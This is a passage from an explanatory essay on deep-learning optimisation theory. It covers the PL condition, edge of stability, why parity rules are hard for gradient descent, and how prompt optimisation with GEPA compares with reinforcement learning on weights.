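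Near-linearity also leaves out much of what makes networks useful. Huang and Deng explain that a network's features hardly change in this regime, which theorists call lazy training. Lazy training therefore doesn't describe a vision network that gradually builds a dog detector out of detectors for fur and eyes.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A weaker property than a bowl shape is enough to guarantee fast progress. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which dates from 1963, requires the loss to be steep wherever it is far above its lowest value. Let L be the loss, L* its lowest possible value and ‖∇L‖ the length of the gradient. The condition holds if there is a constant μ above zero such that, at every point,

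½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*).

The derivation also needs a limit on how sharply the loss curves. If the curvature never exceeds β, then moving the weights from w to w′ gives a loss of

L(w′) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·(w′ − w) + (β/2)‖w′ − w‖².

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, derive the guarantee in three steps:

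1. Take a gradient step of size 1/β, so that w′ − w = −∇L(w)/β. Substituting this gives L(w′) ≤ L(w) − ‖∇L(w)‖²/2β.
2. By the PL condition, ½‖∇L(w)‖² is at least μ(L(w) − L*), so L(w′) ≤ L(w) − (μ/β)(L(w) − L*).
3. Subtract L* from both sides to get L(w′) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/β)(L(w) − L*).

The gap between the loss and its lowest value therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Karimi et al. give the example of x² + 3 sin²x, which is not bowl-shaped but satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. Its curvature never exceeds 8, so each step removes at least 1/256 of the gap, and a thousandfold reduction takes at most 1,765 steps. The guarantee is often very pessimistic. Starting from x = 3, for example, eight steps reduce the gap by a factor of about 8,000.

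The condition can't hold across the whole loss landscape of a typical deep network. It would make every stationary point a global minimum, and Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that such networks have stationary points that are not optimal. *Glocal Smoothness* (2025) nevertheless treats it as a reasonable local model of some networks. For squared error, the local value of μ depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. If this eigenvalue is positive, then whatever the errors on the training examples, some small change to the weights would reduce them. Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that sufficiently wide networks meet a version of the condition around their starting point.

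Newer proofs cover transformers, but with similar restrictions. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves the condition only near well-chosen starting points. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) analyses a transformer learning one particular task, and there the condition holds only after an initial phase of training.

Networks of realistic size often fail to meet this condition. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks with slightly more neurons than they need can violate it even right next to a global minimum. Islamov and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on text and estimated that the μ that would fit its path was about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. Even if the curvature never exceeded 1, a μ of 10⁻⁷ would guarantee only that the gap halves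 every 7 million steps. The network learned much faster than that, so the condition can't explain its progress.

Large language models pose a further problem because they have far more training examples than weights. The model with 8 billion weights mentioned earlier trained on 15 trillion tokens. With fewer weights than examples, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is always zero, and there may be no setting of the weights that fits all the data exactly. Liu, Zhu and Belkin suggest a weaker condition that holds only until the loss falls to some threshold. Their conjecture that many large systems behave this way throughout training remains unproven.

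Islamov and colleagues propose replacing the PL condition with one that requires the downhill direction for each example to point towards the nearest solution, with some allowance for error. The new condition allows saddles and local minima, but it gives a weaker guarantee of convergence. Their measurements on several types of network, including a transformer, are consistent with the condition.

### The edge of stability

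The PL derivation also assumes that the steps are small enough for the curvature β. For any step size η, the same calculation guarantees that each step reduces the loss by at least η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖². This guaranteed reduction falls to zero when β reaches 2/η, and training often takes place at almost exactly that curvature.

The loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, shows why 2/η is critical. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With a step size of 0.01, the critical curvature is 200:

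| Curvature S | Each step multiplies x by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | x jumps across the minimum and gets closer |
| 200 | −1 | x jumps back and forth for ever |
| 250 | −1.5 | x jumps across and gets further away |

The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained an image-recognition transformer with a step size of 0.01 and measured its sharpness throughout. The sharpness rose to 200 by about step 2,900. At that point the weights began to make growing jumps back and forth across a narrow valley in the loss, and the loss started to rise. Then the sharpness suddenly fell below 200, the jumps shrank, and the cycle began again. The loss often rose for a few steps but kept falling over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of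 stability.

The jumps themselves reduce the sharpness. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the middle of the valley, along the sharpest direction u. To a good approximation, the gradient there is

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where the loss gradient ∇L, the sharpness S and its gradient ∇S all refer to the middle of the valley. The second term causes the jumping. It changes sign whenever x does, so it averages out over time. The third term contains x², so it always has the same sign, and following it downhill leads towards lower sharpness. Larger jumps therefore produce a stronger correction.

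Cohen and colleagues used this to work out the average path of the weights, which they call the central flow. When only one direction is at the critical curvature, the flow is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average squared size of the jumps. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so the researchers could calculate it without simulating the jumps. In the image-recognition experiment, the calculated value matched the measured jumps, and the weights stayed close to the predicted path. They moved much further from the path that ignores the jumps. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, which explains how training can make progress while the measured loss goes up and down.

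The derivation is informal and does not explain why sharpness rises. It covers training on the whole dataset at every step, whereas most training uses a small random batch, although similar behaviour occurs there too.

*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends the theory to Adam and AdamW, the optimisers used to train most language models. It separates three timescales. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the jumps grow and shrink over many steps, and the middle of the path drifts more slowly still. The central flow averages over the two faster motions. Another model, rod flow, averages only over the individual jumps, so it also tracks how their size changes. Both followed the actual weights closely in tests on several types of network.

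This work helps explain how descent still works in a landscape that should be too steep for its step size, but not why the regions descent can pass through contain good solutions.

### Paths between solutions

Descent works more easily if good solutions are plentiful and connected. Every network has many equivalent settings of its weights, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

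The straight line between two equivalent settings of the weights can pass through much worse ones. In the power-of-two network from the Number Game, the two neurons have offsets of 0 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −2. Swapping the neurons gives another perfect network. Halfway between the two networks, the offsets and output weights are all −0.5, so the output for every power of two is −0.5 when it should be 1.

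One spare neuron is enough to create a path with no error at all. Call the original neurons A and B and the spare one C, and let C start with an output weight of 0:

1. Change C's input weights and offset until they match A's. C has no effect on the output yet, so the loss stays at zero.
2. Move A's output weight gradually to C. The two neurons compute the same thing, so their total contribution does not change.
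3. A is now spare, so use it in the same way to take over B's role. Then use B to take over the role that C has been holding.

Paths of low loss seem to connect separately trained networks. Huang and Deng review experiments in which these paths were curved and had almost constant loss, while the straight lines between the networks crossed regions of high loss. They also cite a proof that in sufficiently large networks with activation functions like the ReLU, all weight settings with loss below any given value form one connected region. For networks in general, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the existence of large connected regions of low loss as a conjecture.

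Connected solutions can still differ. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) found that two optimisers reached qualitatively different solutions with similar accuracy on test data. Connectivity also doesn't guarantee that descent from a random starting point will reach the low-loss region.

### Degenerate directions

While C was spare, its input weights could change without affecting the output. Singular learning theory studies these degenerate directions, in which moving the weights slightly leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, at least to a first approximation. They seem to be very common. Huang and Deng report that in trained networks the loss curves strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most others.

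Degenerate directions make good solutions easier to find. Suppose two weights, a and b, range over a square of side 1 centred on the minimum, and a setting is good if its loss is below 0.0001. If the loss is a² + b², the good settings form a disc that covers 0.03% of the square. If the loss is a², the b direction is degenerate because changing b doesn't affect the loss, and the good settings form a strip that covers 2% of the square, about 64 times as much.

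Singular learning theory measures this with the local learning coefficient, λ. For small ε, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. In the example, λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A minimum that curves upwards in all N directions has a λ of N/2, and degenerate directions lower it. If several regions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner with n examples gives each a posterior probability roughly proportional to n^−λ. With a million examples, lowering λ by ½ makes a region about 1,000 times as probable.

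The Bayesian result does not transfer directly to gradient descent, because descent's chance of ending in a region is not proportional to the region's volume. Zach Furman describes a separate effect in his January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* and the discussion below it. The gradient is zero along a degenerate direction and small near one, so descent has difficulty leaving a degenerate region. This may affect which of several good solutions training reaches, but it can also stall training at a bad point, as in the longer chains of weights.

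### Furman's hypothesis

In the same essay, Furman proposes that deep learning works because descent performs a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The theoretical ideal for this kind of search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and favours short ones, but no computer can carry it out. Furman suggests that descent on weights finds similar solutions by a completely different method.

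His clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on about 30% of the possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, over a few thousand steps, its accuracy on the rest rose to almost perfect. Researchers who examined its weights found that it had replaced its memorised answers with a method, placing the numbers around a circle and adding them by combining angles.

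Furman admits that such clean results are rare. In this one, the transformer already fitted its training data when the change happened, and Furman attributes the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The example therefore shows that training can move from one good fit to a better one, but it doesn't explain how descent found the first good fit.

His account of the search centres on the map from weights to functions. To compute the loss, the map turns a setting of the weights into a function, and a measure such as squared error compares that function with the data. The measure is simple and bowl-shaped, so if a network's outputs could move in a straight line from their current values to the correct ones, the loss would fall all the way. Whether a target is learnable must therefore depend mainly on which paths the map provides. The two thresholds illustrate this, since they used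 the same examples and the same squared error and differed only in the map from t to the outputs.

Furman conjectures that programs with shared parts lie close together in the space of weights, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones. Descent could then build a complicated program in stages. If he is right, weights are easier to search than program text because the space of weights contains paths between programs that are not connected in text.

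Furman leaves the most important steps unexplained. Nobody has a precise definition of a program in a continuous space of weights. If one network changes smoothly into another that uses a different method, there is no obvious point at which the program changes. Furman thinks degenerate directions may help, because a network with a spare neuron is effectively a smaller network, but he does not develop the idea in the essay. He also does not identify the property of the map that provides good paths, and says his argument has "merely located the mystery".

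Furman also assumes that the choice of optimiser is secondary. This assumption is more convincing when applied to whether training succeeds than to which solution it finds. Many optimisers succeed on the same networks, but the central-flow results show that the step size affects the path through the weights, and different optimisers can reach qualitatively different solutions.

### Objections to the hypothesis

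Some readers of the essay questioned what the hypothesis claims. Artemy pointed out that any network is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture are programs of the same length. He thought Furman must mean that training finds simple functions. Furman replied that there is a level between the network and the function, the effective program, which can be much simpler than the full network if many of the network's parts are idle or redundant. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same loss but can have different gradients, so training can change them differently. This is a good reason not to talk only about functions, but it makes the lack of a definition of "effective program" a more serious problem.

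Artemy also noted that architecture and training on altered copies of the data affect how well networks generalise. A general preference for simplicity would not obviously explain this.

Another reader, who had a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory, first thought the essay was making the familiar point that programs are a kind of curve fitted to data. Furman answered that he meant the reverse, that fitting a network looks like ordinary curve fitting but is actually a search for programs. Polynomial regression also fits curves, but it can't find arbitrary algorithms. The reader then asked who would disagree, since he already expected networks to be about as modular as biological systems. Furman said that many researchers still see networks as opaque function approximators. By the end, they disagreed mostly about whether the idea was new or surprising, and neither had offered a test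 that could disprove the idea.

A third reader, Mixa, pointed out that some rules, such as parities, are short and simple as programs, but descent finds them very slowly or not at all. Furman agreed, and added that descent can't efficiently learn pseudorandom functions, although a large enough network could hold one in its weights. So simplicity alone can't determine what descent will find. Eight months later, Furman and colleagues reached a compatible result with tree tensor networks, where a target can be easy to write down and have no bad minima of minimum norm, yet still be out of reach.

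## What can gradient descent on weights not find cheaply?

Parity is the standard example of a rule that fits on one line but takes a very long time to learn as weights. Each input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are on, and 0 otherwise. One such rule is "an odd number of bits 3, 17 and 41 are on." The learner sees random strings with their answers and has to work out which bits the rule uses.

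A small network can represent any such rule, but finding the weights is difficult. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that a single hidden layer needs only one more ReLU neuron than there are chosen bits, so four neurons are enough for a rule about three bits.

### Three bits out of fifty

There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits from 50, and a computer can test them all. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so 20 examples almost always leave only the right one. The search takes about 40,000 checks, because it takes two checks on average to rule out a wrong candidate.

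Testing every candidate stops being practical when the rule uses more bits. There are 126 trillion ways to choose 25 bits from 50. But linear algebra still works, because each example gives an equation. Let s₁ be 1 if the rule uses bit 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the other bits. With three bits, three examples can settle the rule:

- The string 100 has the answer 1, so s₁ is odd, which means s₁ = 1.
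- The string 110 has the answer 1, so s₁ + s₂ is odd and s₂ = 0.
- The string 011 has the answer 1, so s₂ + s₃ is odd and s₃ = 1.

The rule therefore uses bits 1 and 3. For d bits, this method, called Gaussian elimination, needs about d examples and d³ operations (Kim and Suzuki, 2024, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*). With 50 bits, that is roughly 50 examples and 125,000 operations, however many of the bits the rule uses.

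### What the gradient reveals about the rule

Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings. If the correct rule uses three bits, a guess with two of them right scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right, so accuracy doesn't show whether a wrong guess is close.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a limit on the gradient. Write the answers as +1 and −1, and let h(x) be the right answer for the string x and p(x) the network's output. For the squared error ½(p − h)², the argument goes as follows:

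1. The gradient is the average of (p(x) − h(x))∇p(x) over all strings, where ∇p lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. Only the average of h(x)∇p(x) depends on the rule.
2. This average measures how strongly the rule correlates with the slopes. Different parity rules are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. The squared correlations, added up over all the candidate rules, therefore come to at most G², the average squared length of ∇p.
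3. With M candidate rules, the part of the gradient that depends on the rule has an average squared size of at most G²/M.

If the rule uses three of the 50 bits, M is 19,600, so the useful part of the gradient is typically no larger than G/140. If the rule can use any subset of the bits, M is 2⁵⁰ and the limit is about G/34,000,000. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a random error of roughly G/√B. Detecting the useful part therefore takes around M examples, which is about 20,000 for three bits and 10¹⁵ for an arbitrary subset.

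The limit holds for every architecture, including deeper and wider networks. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained ReLU networks to compute the parity of a random subset of a string's bits, accuracy fell as the strings got longer. At about 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

Gradient descent shares this weakness with all statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that such algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn parities. Gaussian elimination avoids the problem because it combines individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averages can miss the constraints in individual examples.

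### Hidden progress

Networks do learn parities of a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 types of network to compute the parity of two to four bits in strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits. With a suitable learning rate, every type learned every combination of parity size and string length within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Several types also learned the parity of three bits in strings of 50.

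The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, where n is the total number of bits and k is the number chosen. This is close to the limit for statistical query algorithms, which need about nᵏ queries. With 50 bits, nᵏ is 125,000 for three chosen bits and about 10¹⁷ for ten.

The loss stayed almost flat for most of each run and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this drop was not the lucky end of a random search. None of a million runs finished much sooner than usual, whereas some random searches would have. The time taken also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples came up.

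The proposed explanation is that the gradient slightly favours the chosen bits from the start. The gradient for a weight on a chosen bit depends on how well the neuron's on-off pattern correlates with the parity of the other k − 1 chosen bits, while the gradient for a weight on any other bit depends on the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits, which is usually weaker. Weights on the chosen bits therefore grow a little faster, and the difference builds up long before it is visible in the loss. The proof for ordinary ReLU networks requires starting weights of ±1 and very large batches, but measurements during training showed similar differences in less restricted settings.

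Extra parallel computing helps less here than in a random search, where a thousand independent attempts would find the answer about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues found that widening the network soon stopped reducing training time, because each step of this gradual growth depends on the one before.

### Leap complexity

A rule is much easier to learn if parts of it are useful on their own. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four unknown bits, each written as +1 or −1:

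- z₁z₂z₃z₄, which is the parity of the four bits;
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, which they call a staircase.

In the staircase, the first term lets the network find z₁ without the other bits. Once it has found z₁, the second term makes z₂ easy to find, and so on. The parity has no such first step, so the network has to find all four bits together.

The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits the network must find at once when it learns the function's terms in the best possible order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the parity has a leap of 4. Finding L new bits among d takes about d^(L−1) steps, or d steps if L is 1. With 100 bits, that is about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the parity, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

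In one experiment with 100 bits, a network learned a sum of four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. Each product contained all the bits of the one before and added at most 5 new ones, so the largest leap was 5. The network learned the products in order, with a plateau before each. By the same formula, learning the 14-bit product alone would take about 10²⁶ steps.

The general claim that the leap determines training time is a conjecture. The proof covers only two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on a particular family of functions with Gaussian inputs.

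### Exceptions for unusual networks

These limits apply to ordinary networks trained in ordinary ways. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, if the batches are small enough for the precision of the gradient. For example, if the computer rounds each slope in the gradient to the nearest 1/256, batches of fewer than 32 examples are small enough. At that precision, with batches of many more than 65,536 examples, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query algorithm. But the proof uses networks designed to carry out the algorithm, so someone must already know the algorithm.

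The starting weights also affect what gradient descent can learn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that a two-layer ReLU network can learn parities of nearly all the bits if its weights start at +1 or −1. The paper also proves that gradient descent with limited precision fails on such parities from Gaussian starting weights, at least for one type of loss.

The statistical query argument shows that every algorithm fails on some parity, but it doesn't show whether a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits, is hard. Shoshani and Shamir proved that every sufficiently large parity is hard to learn for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with added noise. For a run of 1,000 steps with starting weights of variance 1, their theorem applies only to parities of about 1,700 bits or more. Training fails in practice at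 much smaller sizes, so the theorem explains only part of the difficulty.

### Limits on every efficient method

Parity becomes hard for other methods too if some of the answers are wrong. If 5% are wrong, a set of 50 examples, enough for a 50-bit string, has no errors about 8% of the time, so a computer can repeat the elimination on different sets until the result fits the rest of the data. With 1,000 bits it needs 1,000 examples, and the chance that all are right is about 5 in 10²³. The best-known general algorithm, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, is faster than trying every subset but still far too slow for long strings. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes the problem as central to cryptography, and reports a conjecture that it stays hard even if the proportion of errors shrinks as the strings get longer.

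*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* (2025) reports that when there are k chosen bits out of n and some answers are wrong, no known algorithm does fundamentally better than a running time of n to a power proportional to k. Gradient descent on weights is therefore roughly as good as any other known method on this version of the problem. For three bits out of 50, testing all 19,600 candidates still works, given more examples.

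Cryptography also supplies rules that no efficient method can learn. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key, and without the key no efficient test can distinguish its answers from coin flips. If an efficient learner could study some of these answers and then predict new ones with noticeably more than 50% accuracy, it would be such a test, because nobody can predict coin flips. So no efficient learner can do this, whether it stores its hypotheses as weights, text or programs. Like most of modern cryptography, this argument assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

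Blum and Rivest showed in 1992 that finding the best weights for a network with just two hidden neurons is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a huge range of problems that have no known efficient solution. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues add that the task stays NP-hard even when some choice of the network's weights fits the data perfectly. The result concerns the most difficult data, and it doesn't rule out fitting the same data with a larger network.

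| Task | Ordinary gradient training | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of many bits, all answers right | Hard | Easy with linear algebra |
| Parity of many bits, some answers wrong | Hard | No efficient method known |
| Pseudorandom function | Hard | Hard if one-way functions exist |
| Best weights for two hidden neurons, worst-case data | Hard | Hard unless every problem in NP is easy |

Other methods have a clear advantage over weights only on the parity problem with correct answers. That advantage comes from solving linear equations and has little to do with readability, since a search that tried readable rules one by one would also fail on a parity of 25 bits out of 50.

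### Teaching the steps

Parity becomes easy to learn when the training data includes the intermediate steps. For a rule about bits 3, 17 and 41, the data could give the parity of bits 3 and 17, then the final answer. Each step combines only two values. With 25 chosen bits out of 50, the network has to learn 24 such steps, each with at most 2,628 possible pairs. Without the steps, it has to find the right rule among 126 trillion.

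Wies, Levine and Shashua trained transformers the size of the language model BERT to tell whether the number of 1s in half of the input bits was odd or even, a task called parity (*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, 2022). A transformer trained without the intermediate steps of the calculation had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than 2 million updates, but it learned the task easily when the steps were included. Kim and Suzuki later proved that a simplified transformer can learn any parity in a single update if the training data include the correct intermediate steps.

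A network can sometimes learn parity from intermediate steps without having to write them out when it answers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained only on final answers reached 66% accuracy on 8 bits and 50% on longer strings. Those that learned to write out the steps reached 100% on every length from 8 to 256 bits, but fell to about 50% when the researchers erased the steps. Other models were given the running parity as an extra training target but had to answer immediately, and 15 of 18 solved the task.

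Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, instead removed the written steps gradually during training. They proved that a simplified transformer can learn a parity with the steps and then compute it without them, although learning to compute it directly from scratch is computationally hard. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for parities that use a fixed fraction of all the bits. Computing the answer directly can be less reliable, though. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running total that wraps round like a clock, accuracy on unusual inputs fell as they removed more steps.

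The steps should also be consistent. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes tests on strings of 100 bits. When every example went through the chosen bits in the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on how many bits were chosen. When each example used a random order, the number of examples needed grew almost in proportion to the number of chosen bits, but the task was still easier than with no steps.

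However, somebody has to supply the intermediate labels, and the first label already reveals two of the chosen bits. Wies and colleagues proved that with enough intermediate labels a network can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. This includes pseudorandom functions, but only someone with the key could write the labels for those. Intermediate labels are therefore useful for teaching a network a known procedure, but much less useful for discovering an unknown one.

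### Do natural tasks contain parities?

Researchers usually reply to these results that such problems seldom arise in natural data. Networks learn to recognise dogs and to write fluent English, so these tasks must have some structure that parity lacks.

Leap complexity suggests that the structure might be a set of features that are each worth learning by themselves. For example, fur makes a photograph more likely to show a dog even if the network hasn't yet learned to recognise ears or a snout.

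Natural inputs are also rarely as uniform as random bits. Suppose each of the 50 bits is on in only 10% of strings, and the rule uses three of them. When one of these three is on, the answer is 1 for 82% of strings. When a bit that the rule ignores is on, the answer is 1 for only 24% of strings. A network can easily detect this difference. If the rule uses 25 bits instead, the figures are 50.2% and 49.8%, and the problem is hard again.

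Arithmetic is the clearest counterexample to the reply. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model added 8-digit numbers with about 35% accuracy without intermediate calculations and over 99% with them. Tsilivis and colleagues cite similar work on multiplication, which seemed impossible to learn directly but became learnable when the researchers started with written steps and gradually removed them.

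Gradient descent can also fail when the answer is a parity of just a few features that the network must first learn to recognise in images. In an artificial task from another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of small pictures of sloping lines, and the answer depended on whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. A network trained only on the final answers succeeded with one or two pictures but failed with three, even after 20,000 steps. When it was also trained on a label for each picture, it found a good solution within 2,500 steps.

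The success of networks is weaker evidence for the reply than it seems, because people mostly use networks for tasks that networks can learn. If some natural data contained a rule like parity and a network failed to learn it, the data would probably look like noise. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as language processing contain parity-like parts.

The choice of training data can also make a hard target easier to learn. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some families of rules can be learned from well-chosen training inputs but may not be learnable from inputs like those in the test. Tsilivis and colleagues see written steps as a related way of changing the training data. Internet text contains many worked solutions, which may be part of the reason language models can do arithmetic. If so, their success depends on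 people having written the steps down and doesn't show that the targets were easy.

Imitative generalisation could have an advantage on tasks of this kind. A readable z can express a parity in one line, and it would achieve a far higher likelihood than the unrestricted neural baseline could reach in a reasonable time. The search for z would still have to include parities, but a language model that proposes rules might suggest them.

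## How does searching over readable text compare with training weights?

Language models already propose and revise written hypotheses in prompt optimisation, which improves a model's instructions while its weights stay fixed. On several tasks, prompt optimisation has beaten training the weights with reinforcement learning, using far fewer trials. Searching over text works best when examples are scarce and the only other signal is a score. Training weights works better when training runs for longer or has correct answers to learn from. Imitative generalisation would have to compete with weight training under those conditions.

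### Words and gradients

A language model looks up each token in a table that turns it into a list of numbers. The loss changes smoothly with those numbers, so backpropagation can find which way to move them to reduce the loss. But a small step away from the numbers for "powers" gives a list that belongs to no token. A search can keep that list, which may work well but is no longer text, or it can switch to the nearest real token, which may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts how the loss will change.

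Trying every one-token change is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a set of instructions 100 tokens long can be changed in about 5 million ways, and testing each on 50 examples would take 250 million runs of the model. Methods such as GCG use gradients to help pick promising swaps, but *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* points out that such methods can produce random-looking strings.

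Most methods that keep the text readable use a language model to suggest edits. The model can skip nearly all of the 5 million neighbours because it has learned what sensible instructions look like, and it can change a whole paragraph at once. Some of these methods describe the model's written criticism as a gradient. The criticism suggests a direction, but nothing guarantees that a small enough step in that direction will help.

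### GEPA step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the search method that most of the experiments below use. It needs some examples and a way to score the model's answers, and it works best with written feedback too, such as a compiler's error messages. One scored run on one example is a trial. The search has six steps:

1. Start a pool with the original instructions, and score them on a fixed set of examples.
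2. Pick one set of instructions from the pool and run the model with it on a few other examples, keeping everything the model writes along the way.
3. Show a language model the instructions, the transcripts, the scores and any feedback. It diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
4. Run the model on the same few examples with the new instructions, and discard them if the score has not improved.
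5. If it has improved, score the new instructions on the fixed set and add them to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of trials runs out, then return the instructions with the best average on the fixed set.

One system that Agrawal and colleagues improved with GEPA searches for documents twice to answer a question. The original instructions for the second search were only to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version explains that the first search often covers only one part of the question, and that the second should look for what is missing. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

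The choice in step 2 keeps the pool varied. Suppose the pool holds three sets of instructions. Set A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, set B gets only question 4 right, and set C gets questions 1 and 2 right. GEPA excludes C because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. It then picks A three times out of four and B one time in four, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the best score. A search that always revised the best instructions would pick A every time, even though only B gets question 4 right. On four tasks, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, while a search of that kind raised it by 6.1. In one run, that search found an improvement at the first attempt and used the rest of its budget on revisions that failed.

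### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that also served as the rival to evolution strategies. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. GRPO trained only an adapter, though training all the weights gave a similar result. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Before | GRPO (weights) | GEPA (text) |
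|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

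GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and its average was about 6 percentage points higher. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which require searching for documents in stages, so written advice about what to look for next is very useful. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead was only 0.7 points. GRPO won on AIME by about two problems out of thirty.

Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer trials than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best instructions after 678 trials, while GRPO ran for 24,000. GEPA's full search took 3,593 trials on IFBench and an average of 3,936 across the six tasks, about a sixth of GRPO's budget. Most of these trials only scored candidates on the fixed set. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 training trials to find its best instructions.

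A few hundred trials can improve text this much because each one provides more than a score. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, but a transcript can show the step where the reasoning failed, and an error message may identify the faulty line.

Text is also easier to move between models. Instructions that GEPA optimised on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for instructions optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. An adapter trained for Qwen3 8B would not fit a network with a different architecture.

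GRPO may have been a weak baseline, though. It gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which suggests that the model had learned very little on either task when training stopped.

### Longer training

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, gave reinforcement learning much more time. (Agrawal was one of the team.) They compared text alone, weights alone and a combination that alternates between the two. For both kinds of weight training, they fitted a curve to the accuracy over time and estimated the ceiling it was approaching. The text-only figures in this table are measured scores, and all the figures are percentages:

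| Task | Before | Text alone | Weights alone (ceiling) | Both (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO (predicting what a program returns) | 22.8 | 30.2 | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| HoVer-hard (checking difficult claims) | 2.6 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 25.0 |
| Polaris (mathematics) | 20.0 | – | 46.4 | 49.2 |

On CodeIO, searching over text alone achieved a bit more than a third of the gain that training weights alone was approaching, and on HoVer-hard about half. On Polaris, nearly all the gain came from the weights, even when the system could use both. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which they had prepared specially for the mathematics runs and which followed instructions poorly.

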